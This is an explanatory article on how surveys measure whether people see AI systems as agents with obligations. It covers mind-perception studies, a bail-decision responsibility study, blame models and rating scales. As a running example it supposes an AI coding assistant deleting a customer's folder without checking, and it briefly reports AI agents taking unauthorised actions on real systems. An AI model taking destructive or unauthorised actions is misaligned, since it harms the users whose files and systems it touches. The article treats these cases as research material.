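# How surveys measure whether AI systems are seen as agents with obligations

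## What it means to attribute agency or obligation to an AI system

Researchers study the perceived agency of AI systems by asking members of the public, software developers or the AI systems themselves whether a chatbot, a robot or a self-driving car makes decisions, deserves blame for a bad outcome, or should have acted differently. These surveys measure respondents' judgments about what AI systems can do and what they owe, not whether the systems really are agents or have duties. The work grew out of psychological research on how people recognise minds, and specialists in human–computer interaction and philosophers now contribute to it too.

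People who say that an AI system "should" have done something can mean different things. Suppose that an AI coding assistant deletes a folder of a customer's files, and a researcher asks a thousand people, "Should the AI have checked before deleting the files?" Eight hundred say yes. Some of them think that the assistant had a duty to check and is at fault for neglecting it. Others mean that a competent manufacturer would have built in a confirmation step. Still others are only saying what they would have expected of such a product, as when someone says that a bus should be here by now. The survey records all eight hundred answers as the same "yes", so the result is equally consistent with a public that holds AI systems to account and one in which nobody thinks that software can owe anything to anyone. In 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took unauthorised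 actions on real computer systems, so questions of this form now concern actual events.

### The terms

The word "agency" can mean the ability to pursue a goal, the ability to do wrong, or just the grammatical role of doing something. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone saying that ChatGPT "says" Paris is the capital of France. The verb alone makes ChatGPT the agent of the sentence, whatever the speaker believes about it. The definitions below distinguish these judgments.

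| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A respondent's judgment that something has a property, whether or not it has it | A child says that the moon is following the car |
| Perceived agency | The capacity to plan, pursue goals and control one's own conduct, as a respondent judges it | A chess player says that the program is setting a trap |
| Perceived experience | The capacity to feel, for example pain or pleasure, as a respondent judges it | An owner says that a robot puppy enjoys stroking |
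| Moral agency | The capacity to do right or wrong and to answer for it | An adult who lies to a friend can be at fault |
| Moral patiency | The standing of something that others can wrong | Someone who kicks a dog for fun wrongs the dog |
| Obligation | Something the bearer ought to do, so that failing to do it without excuse is the bearer's fault | A babysitter who promised to stay until ten ought to stay until ten |

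A construct is the judgment or trait that a researcher wants to measure, and an item is one question or statement written to measure it. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people see different machines, the construct was how far 975 US residents regarded various entities as moral agents. One of its two items was "How morally wrong would it be for this entity to harm a person?" and the other was about how far the entity would deserve moral responsibility for a bad outcome.

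Reliability is how consistent a measure is across items, occasions or samples. Answers to the two items tended to rise and fall together, with a Cronbach's alpha (a common index of consistency between items, with a maximum of 1) of 0.82. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct, and consistency between items does not establish it. If the same people said yes to the question about the deleted files every month for a year, the question would be reliable, but it could still be measuring their opinion of the manufacturer.

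### Why agency does not bring obligation with it

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, states representing how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. The definition is fairly undemanding, so many other things meet it or nearly do, and they differ greatly in what people would say they owe.

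A thermostat has little or no claim to agency. List (2025) points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a mechanical description is simpler than saying it "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating, and works just as well, so there is no need to bring in choice. If the house is cold, people blame the installer or whoever set the dial. An ant has a better claim to agency, since it finds food, carries it home and defends its colony, but it still makes little sense to say that an ant has neglected a duty if it drops the food.

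A dog can feel, so people can wrong it, but on most accounts the dog does no moral wrong when it eats the family dinner. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices as examples of moral patients that are not moral agents, and a dog is usually placed with them. A company is nearly the reverse. It has contracts to honour and debts to pay, and List notes that these obligations are distinct from those of its employees, yet few people think that a company feels anything. Respondents in the study by Ladak and colleagues rated a corporation well above all fourteen AI systems on moral agency, but only a little above a robot puppy on the capacity to feel. An adult human can feel, make justified choices and have obligations, which may be why everyday speech seldom separates these properties.

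On List's account, the ant and the dog lack moral cognition, the ability to reason about right and wrong. But having moral cognition does not determine which duties an agent has. Two swimmers at a pool may be equally capable of moral thought, but only the one on duty as a lifeguard is obliged to watch the water. A survey that finds a high score for moral agency therefore hasn't shown that respondents think the AI system had any particular duty, such as checking before deleting.

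Respondents seem to distinguish planning ability from moral agency to some extent. In the ratings that Ladak and colleagues collected, Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, had the highest perceived agency of the AI systems but fairly low moral agency. A Tesla self-driving car had the highest moral agency rating among the AI systems, about level with a chimpanzee. One possible reason is that a car can kill people, unlike a program that plays a board game, so responses to an item about harming a person reflect how dangerous the machine is as well as how much moral agency respondents attribute to it.

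### Where the questions came from

The separation of agency from experience goes back to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), an online survey study by three Harvard psychologists. They wanted to test the common assumption that things differ only in how much mind they have. Their thirteen characters included a frog, a family dog, a five-month-old infant, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God, and a sociable robot, Kismet. In each survey, a respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on one of eighteen mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. Other surveys replaced the capacity with one of six personal judgments, such as which character would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. The psychologists analysed 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

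Gray and colleagues averaged the ratings for each character and ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated ratings. They found two. Experience covered eleven capacities, with hunger, fear and pain the most typical, and accounted for 88 percent of the variation. Agency covered seven, among them self-control, memory and planning, and accounted for another 8 percent. Despite agency's small share, deserving punishment correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22) across the characters. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. The researchers concluded that people link agency to moral agency and responsibility, and experience to moral patiency and rights.

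There are reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to AI. One of the seven agency capacities was "morality", which Gray and colleagues explained to respondents as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. The agency score therefore partly measured moral agency, which may explain part of its correlation with punishment. The correlations also rest on only thirteen characters, of which one, Kismet, was a machine. Finally, Gray and colleagues asked about punishment for a death that had already happened, not about what Kismet ought to do.

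Ladak and colleagues describe earlier work in which Jacobs and colleagues applied the scheme of agency and experience to products such as Alexa, Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then to ChatGPT. Respondents gave ChatGPT more agency than experience, and both ratings rose after they saw three short prompts with its replies. Ladak and colleagues' own results were less clear-cut than those from 2007. The link between perceived agency and moral agency held for AI systems but was weaker than for other entities, and perceived experience predicted moral agency about as strongly as perceived agency did. Psychologists have also proposed models of mind perception with one, three or five dimensions, but the original two remain in wide use. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) uses them for AI companions while acknowledging an alternative model with three dimensions,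 body, heart and mind.

### Whether the attributions are correct

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sorts philosophers' views on AI and moral agency into two camps. On accommodating views, an AI system with a sufficiently complex functional organisation could be a moral agent. On sceptical views, current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

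*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that large language models are not responsible for what they produce. On Keshet's account, responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have mental states that mean something to it and be able to regard an action as its own. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it, so a thermometer that shows the wrong number is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer. A model computes probabilities for the possible next pieces of text, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. A second run may produce a different answer, but Keshet attributes this to randomness rather than choice. Keshet accepts that people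 can grade a model's output as correct or incorrect, but anything with a standard to meet can be graded this way without being accountable.

List takes a functionalist approach and asks whether treating a system as an agent, with goals, alternatives and control over its actions, explains its behaviour better than leaving agency out. For a complex enough AI system, it may. On this view, the fact that the system runs on an algorithm is no objection, because the cells that make up human beings understand nothing either. Keshet rejects this sort of reply, because treating a system as if it had beliefs may help to predict it but does not show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. List, however, regards explanatory success as evidence of real agency, just as the success of physics is evidence of gravity. The deciding question is whether responsibility requires the system to have a point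 of view of its own, beyond whatever the best explanation of its behaviour requires.

There is less disagreement about current AI systems than about the criteria for attributing agency or obligation. List does not claim that current systems bear moral responsibility, since free will in this modest sense is necessary for it but not sufficient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could in principle be a person without feeling anything, but they think today's AI agents fall short of personhood.

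*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) sets aside the question of what AI systems are and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer when it helps them to do so. Its precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and hear a claim against it when the owner is abroad or hard to trace, without anyone having to believe that the ship has a mind.

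A survey cannot settle whether an AI system is an agent or has obligations. If 70 percent of a national sample said that a chatbot was responsible for bad advice, Keshet could still answer that they were wrong. List would still ask whether the chatbot's behaviour calls for an explanation in terms of agency, and public opinion is poor evidence on that. Leibo and colleagues take a pragmatic view, holding that an entity becomes a person in a community's eyes when its members treat it as one. But they have in mind norms that people enforce, and answering a questionnaire does not enforce a norm. A legislature also could not learn from the answers which obligations are useful to assign.

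The same limit applies when public opinion agrees with a theory. In *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, Noh (2025) conducted a meta-analysis of psychological experiments and found that people treat some AI systems as moral agents without crediting them with consciousness or free will, and also hold users, programmers and manufacturers responsible. Noh sees a close fit with a functionalist conception of moral agency. The findings show how people use the concept, and someone who doubts that AI systems are moral agents can accept them all.

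### Who uses the answers, and who gives them

Designers perhaps have the most direct use for such results. Ladak and colleagues warn that if people see a chatbot or a self-driving car as a moral agent on the level of a corporation, responsibility for harm may shift away from the developers, and the way a product looks and talks can encourage or discourage this perception. List recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made the systems function as moral agents, or if an arrangement exists for someone else to take on the liability. Surveys can show whom the public would blame under either rule. In court, a judge or jury deciding whether a user reasonably relied on an AI system may need to know how ordinary people understand such systems.

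These surveys have three kinds of respondents. People who build AI systems know more than most about how the systems work, and may have a stake in who is blamed. People who use AI, or have only heard of it, make up the samples in most of the research so far, including the 975 US residents above. AI systems are the newest respondents. For *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers asked language models "Are you conscious (understood as the capacity for phenomenal experiences)?" and had them answer with a number from 0 to 10. They asked five questions of this kind about the model's own mind, a hundred times each, and asked separately how far chatbots and human beings have minds. However, a hundred answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred respondents, and a model's answers about its own mind may not be reports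 on that mind.

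## Choosing which obligation or responsibility to ask about

"Responsible" can refer to a duty, as when a babysitter is responsible for a child until the parents come home; to good character, as when a neighbour calls her a responsible girl; or to fault, as when the parents hold her responsible for a broken vase. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists these senses and adds another, the basic capacity to be a moral agent. If a survey asks how responsible an AI system is, each respondent has to pick a sense, and the researcher does not find out which.

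Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, left "responsibility" out of their model because they consider it "a hopelessly equivocal concept". They cite a study in which questions about responsibility mixed together at least four things: wrongfulness, causality, foreknowledge and intention. Some research teams had told participants that moral responsibility meant deserving blame, and others that blame meant being morally responsible. But someone who smashes a car window to free a trapped baby is responsible for the broken glass, and hardly anyone would blame them for it. Because responsibility and blame can differ in this way, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how language models judge social situations, sets separate tasks for each.

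### Eight statements about a bail decision

*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) asked about responsibility using a separate statement for each of eight meanings of the word, drawn from philosophy and psychology. Respondents imagined reading in a newspaper that a court in Broward County, Florida, had started using an AI program in decisions about whether to free defendants on bail before trial. The researchers took 100 real cases from data on COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk from 1 to 10, and treated scores up to 5 as "grant bail" and higher scores as "deny bail".

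In the first study, an AI program or a human adviser advised a human judge, who always followed the advice. In the second, the AI program or a human judge made the decision alone. Each respondent read eight vignettes, four with a human and four with the AI program. The vignettes covered every combination of whether bail was granted and whether the defendant committed a new crime within two years. After each vignette, respondents rated the statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). A random half of respondents read statements about preventing further offences, and the others read matching statements about protecting the defendant's rights. After attention checks, Lima and colleagues kept 200 respondents in the first study and 194 in the second. All were US residents from an online panel, and nearly 60 percent called themselves liberal, compared with about a third of the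 US population.

Before the main surveys, the researchers interviewed six people as they filled in the questionnaire, asking them to paraphrase the questions and say which were hard. Three came from the panel, and three were colleagues who had run such studies and so were not typical respondents. In response to the interviews, the researchers put the case details in a table and reworded some statements to bring people's understanding closer to the intended definitions.

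The table gives the statements about an AI adviser in the "further offences" version. The last two columns show how many points higher respondents rated humans than the AI program on the seven-point scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Notion | Statement | Gap, advisers | Gap, decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "The AI program should ensure that no further offense is committed." | 0.279* | 0.206* |
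| Task | "It is the AI program's task to prevent further offenses." | 0.334* | 0.282* |
| Authority | "The AI program has the authority to prevent further offenses." | 0.753* | 0.885* |
| Power | "The AI program has the skills needed to prevent further offenses." | 0.649* | 0.799* |
| Answerability | "The AI program should justify their advice." | 0.168* | −0.023 |
| Cause | "The AI program's decision led to the occurrence of the reoffense." | 0.115 | 0.086 |
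| Blame | "The AI program should be blamed for the failure to prevent the reoffense." | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Praise | The same form, with praise for preventing a new offence | 0.128 | 0.461* |
| Liability | "The AI program should compensate those harmed by the reoffense." | 0.122 | −0.054 |

Lima and colleagues distinguish between having a task, which an agent must carry out itself, and having an obligation, which requires the agent only to make sure that something gets done.

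The ratings formed two clusters. Ratings of task, authority, power and obligation varied together, and respondents on average agreed with all four. The other cluster was cause, blame, praise and liability, with blame and liability rated lowest. Answerability belonged to neither cluster and got the highest ratings for both humans and AI. Respondents attributed everything in the first cluster more to humans than to AI, by at least 0.206 points, but their ratings of cause, blame and liability did not differ significantly between the two. They praised human decision-makers clearly more than AI ones, but made no such distinction between human and AI advisers.

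A study's findings therefore depend largely on which notion it asks about. A researcher who asked only about authority would report that people assign far less responsibility to an AI judge than to a human one, while one who asked only about blame would report no detectable difference. The obligation gap was the smallest in its cluster, about a quarter of the authority gap for decision-makers.

Ratings also depend on which obligation the statement names. Respondents agreed more strongly that the agent "should ensure" the protection of the defendant's rights than the prevention of new crimes, by 0.987 points for decision-makers and 0.815 for advisers. These differences are three to five times the gap between ratings of humans and AI. Lima and colleagues suggest that a judge has a good deal of control over a defendant's rights, whereas new offences also depend on policing and the defendant's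 choices.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Lima and colleagues conclude that people blame AI programs and humans to a similar degree. The result is consistent with equal blame, but the studies could also have missed a modest gap. The blame gap for advisers was 0.107 points, about half the obligation gap that the researchers treat as meaningful for decision-makers. They chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, and respondents saw the blame statement in only some of the vignettes, which makes the estimate less precise.

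An equivalence test could support a claim of similarity. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.2 points in either direction, and tests whether the data rule out a difference that large. In the usual version, the whole 90 percent confidence interval has to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Lima and colleagues' table of coefficients gives no standard errors. If the standard error for blame were 0.08 in both studies, the interval for decision-makers would run from about −0.11 to 0.16, and the researcher could call the ratings equivalent. For advisers it would run from about −0.02 to 0.24, and the researcher could claim neither a difference nor equivalence.

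If respondents think that neither a judge nor a program should pay compensation, both liability ratings will be low whatever else they think about the two, and an equivalence test would not fix this. Lima and colleagues point out that at least 21 US states pay nothing to people who were wrongly convicted, and that respondents may think compensation is up to the court or the government. Someone could reject the statement about the human judge because the state should pay, and the statement about the program because software has no money. The two ratings would then match for different reasons, hiding a gap that would show up in a case where compensation is normal, such as a car crash. It would help to ask first whether anyone should compensate the victim, and only then who should.

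Other experiments have found a difference in blame. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants judged a human, a company or a robot in scenarios that varied whether the agent knew about a risk and whether harm occurred. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in three of the four conditions, and blamed the company about as much as the human. Ratings of wrongness hardly differed between the three agents, so a survey that asked only about wrongness would have missed most of the difference. Participants also blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it did not, the reverse of the usual pattern for people.

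### Where obligation enters a judgment of blame

The Path Model of Blame, from Malle and colleagues' *A Theory of Blame*, describes the questions people work through before they blame someone. Suppose a hospital visitor slips on a wet floor.

1. People notice that something has happened that breaks a norm. Hospital floors are not supposed to be dangerous.
2. They ask whether an agent caused it. If a pipe burst, they may be upset, but they have nobody to blame. In this case a cleaner had just mopped.
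3. They ask whether the agent did it intentionally, and the answer determines what they ask next.
4. If it was intentional, they consider the agent's reasons. A good justification brings blame down, and a selfish or vengeful motive pushes it up.
5. If it was unintentional, they ask whether the agent should have prevented it. This is where obligation comes in. Putting out a warning sign is part of a cleaner's job.
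6. They then ask whether the agent could have prevented it, which means being able both to foresee the accident and to do something about it. A cleaner who had no signs to put out gets less blame.

On this model, people blame an agent for an unintentional event only if they think or assume that the agent had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it. An earlier version by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) has the same branch for unintentional events, where people consider whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether it could have. People usually consider obligation first because they need less information to settle it, often just the agent's role. But capacity can also create an obligation, as when knowing about a danger obliges someone to take special care.

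The agent must also be a suitable target for blame, which means that the norm applies to it and that it can understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them. A respondent who gives an AI system no blame may think that it isn't that kind of agent, that it had no duty, or that it had a duty but couldn't have known. A single question about blame doesn't show which of these the respondent believes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, turns the model's factors into yes-or-no questions about each of the three legal persons in a case.

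Good evidence supports the order of the early steps. Malle and colleagues describe experiments in which participants read about a bad event and could ask any questions before deciding who was to blame. They mostly asked who or what caused it, then whether it was intentional, then what the reasons were. Participants showed the same preferences when researchers offered them pieces of information and gave them only two seconds to accept or refuse each one. The evidence on obligation is much thinner. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that most studies use stories in which the agent obviously had a duty, so they cannot show what happens when the duty is in doubt.

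Spellman replies in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that people may go back and forth when judging blame, revising their views about causes and about what else could have happened. If so, respondents who have already blamed an AI system might become more willing to say that it had a duty. Asking about the duty before describing any harm would reduce this risk.

The bail results don't fit the Path Model well. Respondents thought that the AI program had less obligation and much less skill than a human, so on the unintentional path it should have received less blame. Lima and colleagues attribute the similar blame to the similar ratings for cause, but in the model causing the event is only a precondition for the later questions. Perhaps respondents saw granting bail as intentional and judged the reasons for it instead. Or perhaps the statement about skills, which covered preventing offences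 in general, didn't measure whether they thought the program could have foreseen this one.

People may also expect different things of robots than of humans. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), the earliest comparison of moral judgments about humans and robots, asked 316 participants separately about permissibility, wrongness and blame. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) then used a dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die and acting sacrifices one to save them. People blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. An obligation item therefore has to name the act, because a question about whether the robot "did its duty" wouldn't show which duty respondents had in mind.

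### What "should" can mean

Four of the eight notions in the bail study use the word "should", but not always in the same way. "Should justify" and "should compensate" concern what the AI program ought to do, while "should be blamed" concerns what other people ought to do to it. The obligation statement, that the program should ensure that no further offence is committed, can be read in at least four ways.

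Like the question about the deleted files, a statement about what an AI program "should" do can refer to the program's own duty, a demand on its makers (as in "the kettle should switch itself off") or an expectation. It can also express a wish, like "every child should have a garden to play in", which someone can endorse without believing that anyone in particular has failed the children who don't have one.

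Lima and colleagues told respondents to answer about the AI program itself. This makes clear what the sentence is about, but not who has the duty, since a sentence about what a kettle should do is also about the kettle without implying that the kettle has a duty.

Their coefficients suggest that many respondents were not thinking of a duty that the program itself had. For a defendant who got bail and committed no new crime, the "further offences" wording, and a respondent who scored zero on the scale of attitudes to AI, the statistical model predicts a rating for the AI decision-maker of 0.64 on obligation, but −0.04 on authority and −0.12 on skills. For a human judge the three predictions are close together, at 0.85, 0.84 and 0.68. Respondents thus leaned towards saying that the program should ensure something that they did not think it had the authority or skills to do. This makes more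 sense if they meant that the court needs a tool that prevents crime, or that they would like less crime, than if they meant that the program itself had a duty. Even so, some may well have thought that it had a duty it could not fulfil.

The same doubt applies to the answerability result. Respondents strongly agreed that AI programs should justify their decisions, and Lima and colleagues take this as a sign that the public wants interpretable AI. But making an AI system interpretable is the developers' job, so if they are right, the statement measures, at least in part, what people want from developers.

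The question "Should the AI have checked before deleting the files?" has all these problems. The items below would replace it, but they are only illustrations, and no study has tested them on respondents. Each would follow the same description: "An AI coding assistant is tidying up a customer's project. It deletes a folder without checking whether the folder is in use." The description doesn't say whether anything important was lost, because the outcome can affect judgments of blame.

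| Illustrative item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Did any of these fail in a duty of their own?" (Yes or no for each: the AI assistant, the company that built it, the customer) | Identifies who had the duty, and allows more than one answer or none |
| "To whom did the AI assistant owe it to check?" (The customer, the company, someone else, nobody in particular; only for people who said that the assistant failed in a duty) | Shows whether the duty is towards someone |
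| "Suppose the assistant had no way of finding out whether the folder was in use. Would that excuse it?" (Yes; no, it would still be at fault; it is not the sort of thing that can be at fault) | Separates a duty from a malfunction |
| "The company ought to have built the assistant so that it checks." (Agree or disagree) | Picks up a requirement on the designers |
| "I would have expected an assistant like this to check." (Agree or disagree) | Picks up an expectation |
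| "It would have been better if the assistant had checked." (Agree or disagree) | Picks up a wish, if the respondent also says that nobody failed in a duty |

The original question would have recorded a "yes" from two kinds of respondent. One says that the assistant failed in a duty, that it owed the check to the customer, and that ignorance would excuse it. This respondent is treating the assistant as something with obligations. The other says that only the company failed and that it should have built in a check, which is a demand on the designers.

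The excuse item is there because "at fault" is ambiguous. People can say that brakes were at fault for a crash without thinking that brakes could have an excuse. *What Is an Excuse?* (Kelly, 2013) distinguishes the judgment that an act is wrong from the judgment that the agent is to blame for it. When someone has an excuse, the act can be wrong without the agent being to blame. So a respondent who accepts the excuse can still believe that the assistant ought to have checked. The option "not the sort of thing that can be at fault" is for respondents who think that the assistant needs no excuse, as most people would say of a baby.

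The set takes longer to answer than one question, and listing the assistant among the possible culprits may prompt some people to accuse it when they would not otherwise have thought of it. Only people who said the assistant had a duty are asked whom it was owed to, so their answers describe that group and not the whole sample. A survey with room for only two questions could keep the one about who failed and the one about the excuse.

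### Duties without feelings

Löhr (2022), in *Robot rights in joint action*, argues that it can make sense to ask what an AI assistant owes a customer even if the assistant feels nothing, though some critics would disagree. Löhr starts from the small duties people acquire when they do something together. If two people are cooking soup and one adds too much salt, the other can ask for an apology or an excuse. The person who added the salt owes this to the other cook in particular, whereas nobody owes taxes to an individual official.

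Löhr then explains the purpose of such talk. People criticize a partner to show the terms on which they are willing to continue cooperating, and apologize to show that they accept those terms. Criticism and apologies would still serve these purposes if the cook were a robot, or any other being, that behaved exactly like a human but had no inner experience. Löhr concludes that it would not be a mistake to apply words like "owe" and "entitled" to such a robot. The argument covers only robots that can tell justified criticism from unjustified, respond to it, and refuse to cooperate, which excludes a robot arm in a factory. Löhr calls the robots that qualify "cooperobs" and thinks they may not exist yet.

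The weakest step in Löhr's argument is the inference that the words are correct because they are useful. An owner who says "bad dog" may well stop the dog from stealing food, but this does not show that the dog neglected a duty. Löhr can reply that a cooperob assesses whether the criticism is fair, whereas a dog does not. Keshet holds that responsibility requires an agent able to commit itself to what it does, and could answer that a robot's apology, however well timed, commits it to nothing. Löhr claims only that it is not implausible that the function of such words determines when people use them correctly.

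Löhr also argues that the duty belongs to the robot, not its maker. When asked why the soup is salty, the robot might say that the measurement was wrong, while the company's engineer could only explain how the learning algorithm works. But this doesn't show that the company owes nothing. A customer could reasonably expect an excuse from the robot and a repair from the company, and Löhr accepts that the owner remains responsible if the robot breaks other people's property.

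A respondent can understand a question about what an AI assistant owes a customer, and answer it consistently, without believing that the assistant feels anything. This fits Noh's evidence on people who treat AI systems as moral agents without attributing consciousness to them. Limiting questions about obligation to respondents who think the system has feelings would therefore be a mistake, as would including ratings of feeling in an obligation score. Asking about obligation and feeling separately lets a researcher check whether people connect the two.

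If the duties come from working together, the description should include what the joint task is and who the AI system is working with. Respondents also need to know whether the system can explain itself, respond to criticism and refuse a request. Otherwise, one person may picture a simple script and another a robot from a film.

Finally, some of these duties may not be moral ones. In one of Löhr's examples, a chess player who accidentally moves the king too far breaks the rules of chess but has not necessarily failed morally. A survey could therefore ask separately whether the assistant did its job badly and whether it did something morally wrong. It could also ask whether respondents agree with statements such as "The assistant owes the customer an apology" and "Telling the assistant that it did wrong is only a way of improving what it does next time." Someone who agrees only with the second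 statement sees the assistant much as the owner sees the dog.

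## Building a rating scale for perceived agency

Researchers who ask whether an AI assistant has duties usually also want to know how much agency respondents see in it. They need both measures to check whether the respondents who think the assistant makes plans and controls itself are also the ones who say it failed in a duty. Measuring perceived agency requires a set of items and a response scale. The scores also depend on what else respondents rate and what they read about the AI system beforehand.

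### Which capacities count as agency

Ladak and colleagues measured perceived agency by asking about planning and self-control. The first item was "To what extent can this entity make plans and work towards goals?" The second asked in the same form about the ability to "exercise self-control". They adapted both items from the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues but left out its "morality" capacity, so a link between agency and moral agency in their data cannot come from asking about morality twice.

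Jaime Banks drew the boundary differently in her 2019 scale of perceived moral agency. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires about robots, describes ten items in two groups. Six make up the morality score, which covers both reasoning and intuition about right and wrong. The other four concern dependency, meaning reliance on programming or human control. Respondents who reject these four are treating the machine as more of an agent, so agency here is close to independence. Ladak and colleagues' respondents placed the chess program AlphaZero among the AI systems highest in agency, but people would probably rate it as dependent on Banks's scale, since most would say it does what its programmers built it to do.

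*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dependency items with positive statements about autonomous reasoning and decisions. The two versions may not be interchangeable. Someone whose chatbot keeps ignoring instructions could deny that it only does what people tell it to do, and still not believe that it has intentions of its own.

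J. Gregory Trafton and colleagues define perceived agency as the belief that something's own thoughts and feelings drive its actions more than its surroundings do. The HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024) lists thirteen items, plus an attention check about whether the entity has a face. Four items are about purposes, such as whether the entity has goals, can create new ones and wanted to act as it did. Four are about dealing with people: communicating, treating others as if they had minds, showing emotions and responding to how people treat it. Three are about versatility, such as whether it can perform many types of tasks. For the last two, respondents say how well they imagine the entity would do at acting in a local play and at planning, cooking and hosting a dinner party.

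The dinner party item suits robots better than chatbots. A language model might suggest a good menu, but a respondent could still give it a low rating because it has no arms. The versatility items also make skill part of the agency score, though ordinary people may not consider skill part of agency. Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people, nearly all of them students, about chatbots that give moral advice. The estimated correlation between perceived intelligence and perceived agency was 0.27, and perceived intelligence did not predict perceived agency once the researchers controlled for other impressions, such as how alive the chatbots seemed. Adding skill items to the agency score would have combined two judgments that were only weakly related among these respondents.

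The database checks each scale against thirteen points of good practice. Trafton and colleagues' scale meets all of them. Banks's meets eleven, missing the requirements to have at least ten respondents for every item in the initial pool and to publish how strongly every item is related to its dimension. Either factor analysis or a Rasch analysis counts as evidence that the items belong together. In the simplest Rasch model, the chance that a respondent agrees with an item is 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), where θ is how much agency the respondent sees in the entity and b is how much agency the item requires. When the two are equal, the chance is one half. "Has goals" would presumably be an easy item for a robot to meet and the dinner party a hard one. If people who see little agency agree with an item as often as people who see a great deal, the item doesn't fit the model and the researcher can drop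 it. *The Perception of Agency* (Trafton, Frazier and colleagues, 2023) also includes a shorter version of the scale.

Banks's morality items have been consistent in later use, and their scores correlate at up to 0.65 with those from a rival measure in *The AI Double Standard* (2024). But they may partly measure approval. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) used them in an experiment where a car on a cliff road either stays in its lane and kills two pedestrians or swerves and goes over the cliff with its driver. A human driver scored 2.68 out of 5 for moral agency after staying in the lane and 4.34 after swerving. An autonomous driving system scored 2.80 after staying and 3.30 after swerving. Respondents may have taken the choice as evidence of how well the driver understands right and wrong, or they may have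 given higher ratings to drivers whose choice they liked.

None of these instruments gives a separate score for obligation. Trafton and colleagues' items contain nothing about right, wrong, blame or duty. Banks's morality score covers telling right from wrong in general, not any particular duty. Ladak and colleagues include moral agency items on harm and responsibility for bad outcomes, but acknowledge that they leave out blame, punishment and praise. A researcher interested in obligation has to add questions about particular duties to any of these scales.

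### Fourteen AI systems and twelve other things

Ladak and colleagues collected 1,108 completed questionnaires through the survey platform Prolific and kept the 975 from people who passed all four attention checks. The sample was representative of the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person rated 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AI systems and 12 other things, so about 490 people rated each entity. For each one, participants saw a name, an image and a two-sentence description, then answered two questions each about agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). The researchers averaged the two answers on each topic.

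| Judgment | Lowest of all | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Highest of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie (robot puppy), 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | Adult human, 93.7 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | Adult human, 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla self-driving car, 54.6 | Adult human, 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.7 | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | Adult human, 95.4 |

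Participants rated all fourteen AI systems as having more agency than the inanimate objects and less than an ant. ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika and the mental health chatbot Wysa ranked in the middle of the AI systems and did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings of moral agency were generally higher and more spread out, with the Roomba about level with a crab, AlphaZero with a chicken and ChatGPT with a cat.

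Agency scores are a poor substitute for asking about moral agency directly. Among the AI systems, at the same level of perceived experience, an agency rating ten points higher was associated with a moral agency rating only 2.8 points higher. Agency and experience together accounted for 11 percent of the variation in moral agency ratings.

### How many items

Ladak and colleagues used only two items per construct to avoid tiring their respondents, who still had to answer 104 questions about the 13 entities. Asking Trafton and colleagues' 13 items for each entity would have required 169 questions for agency alone.

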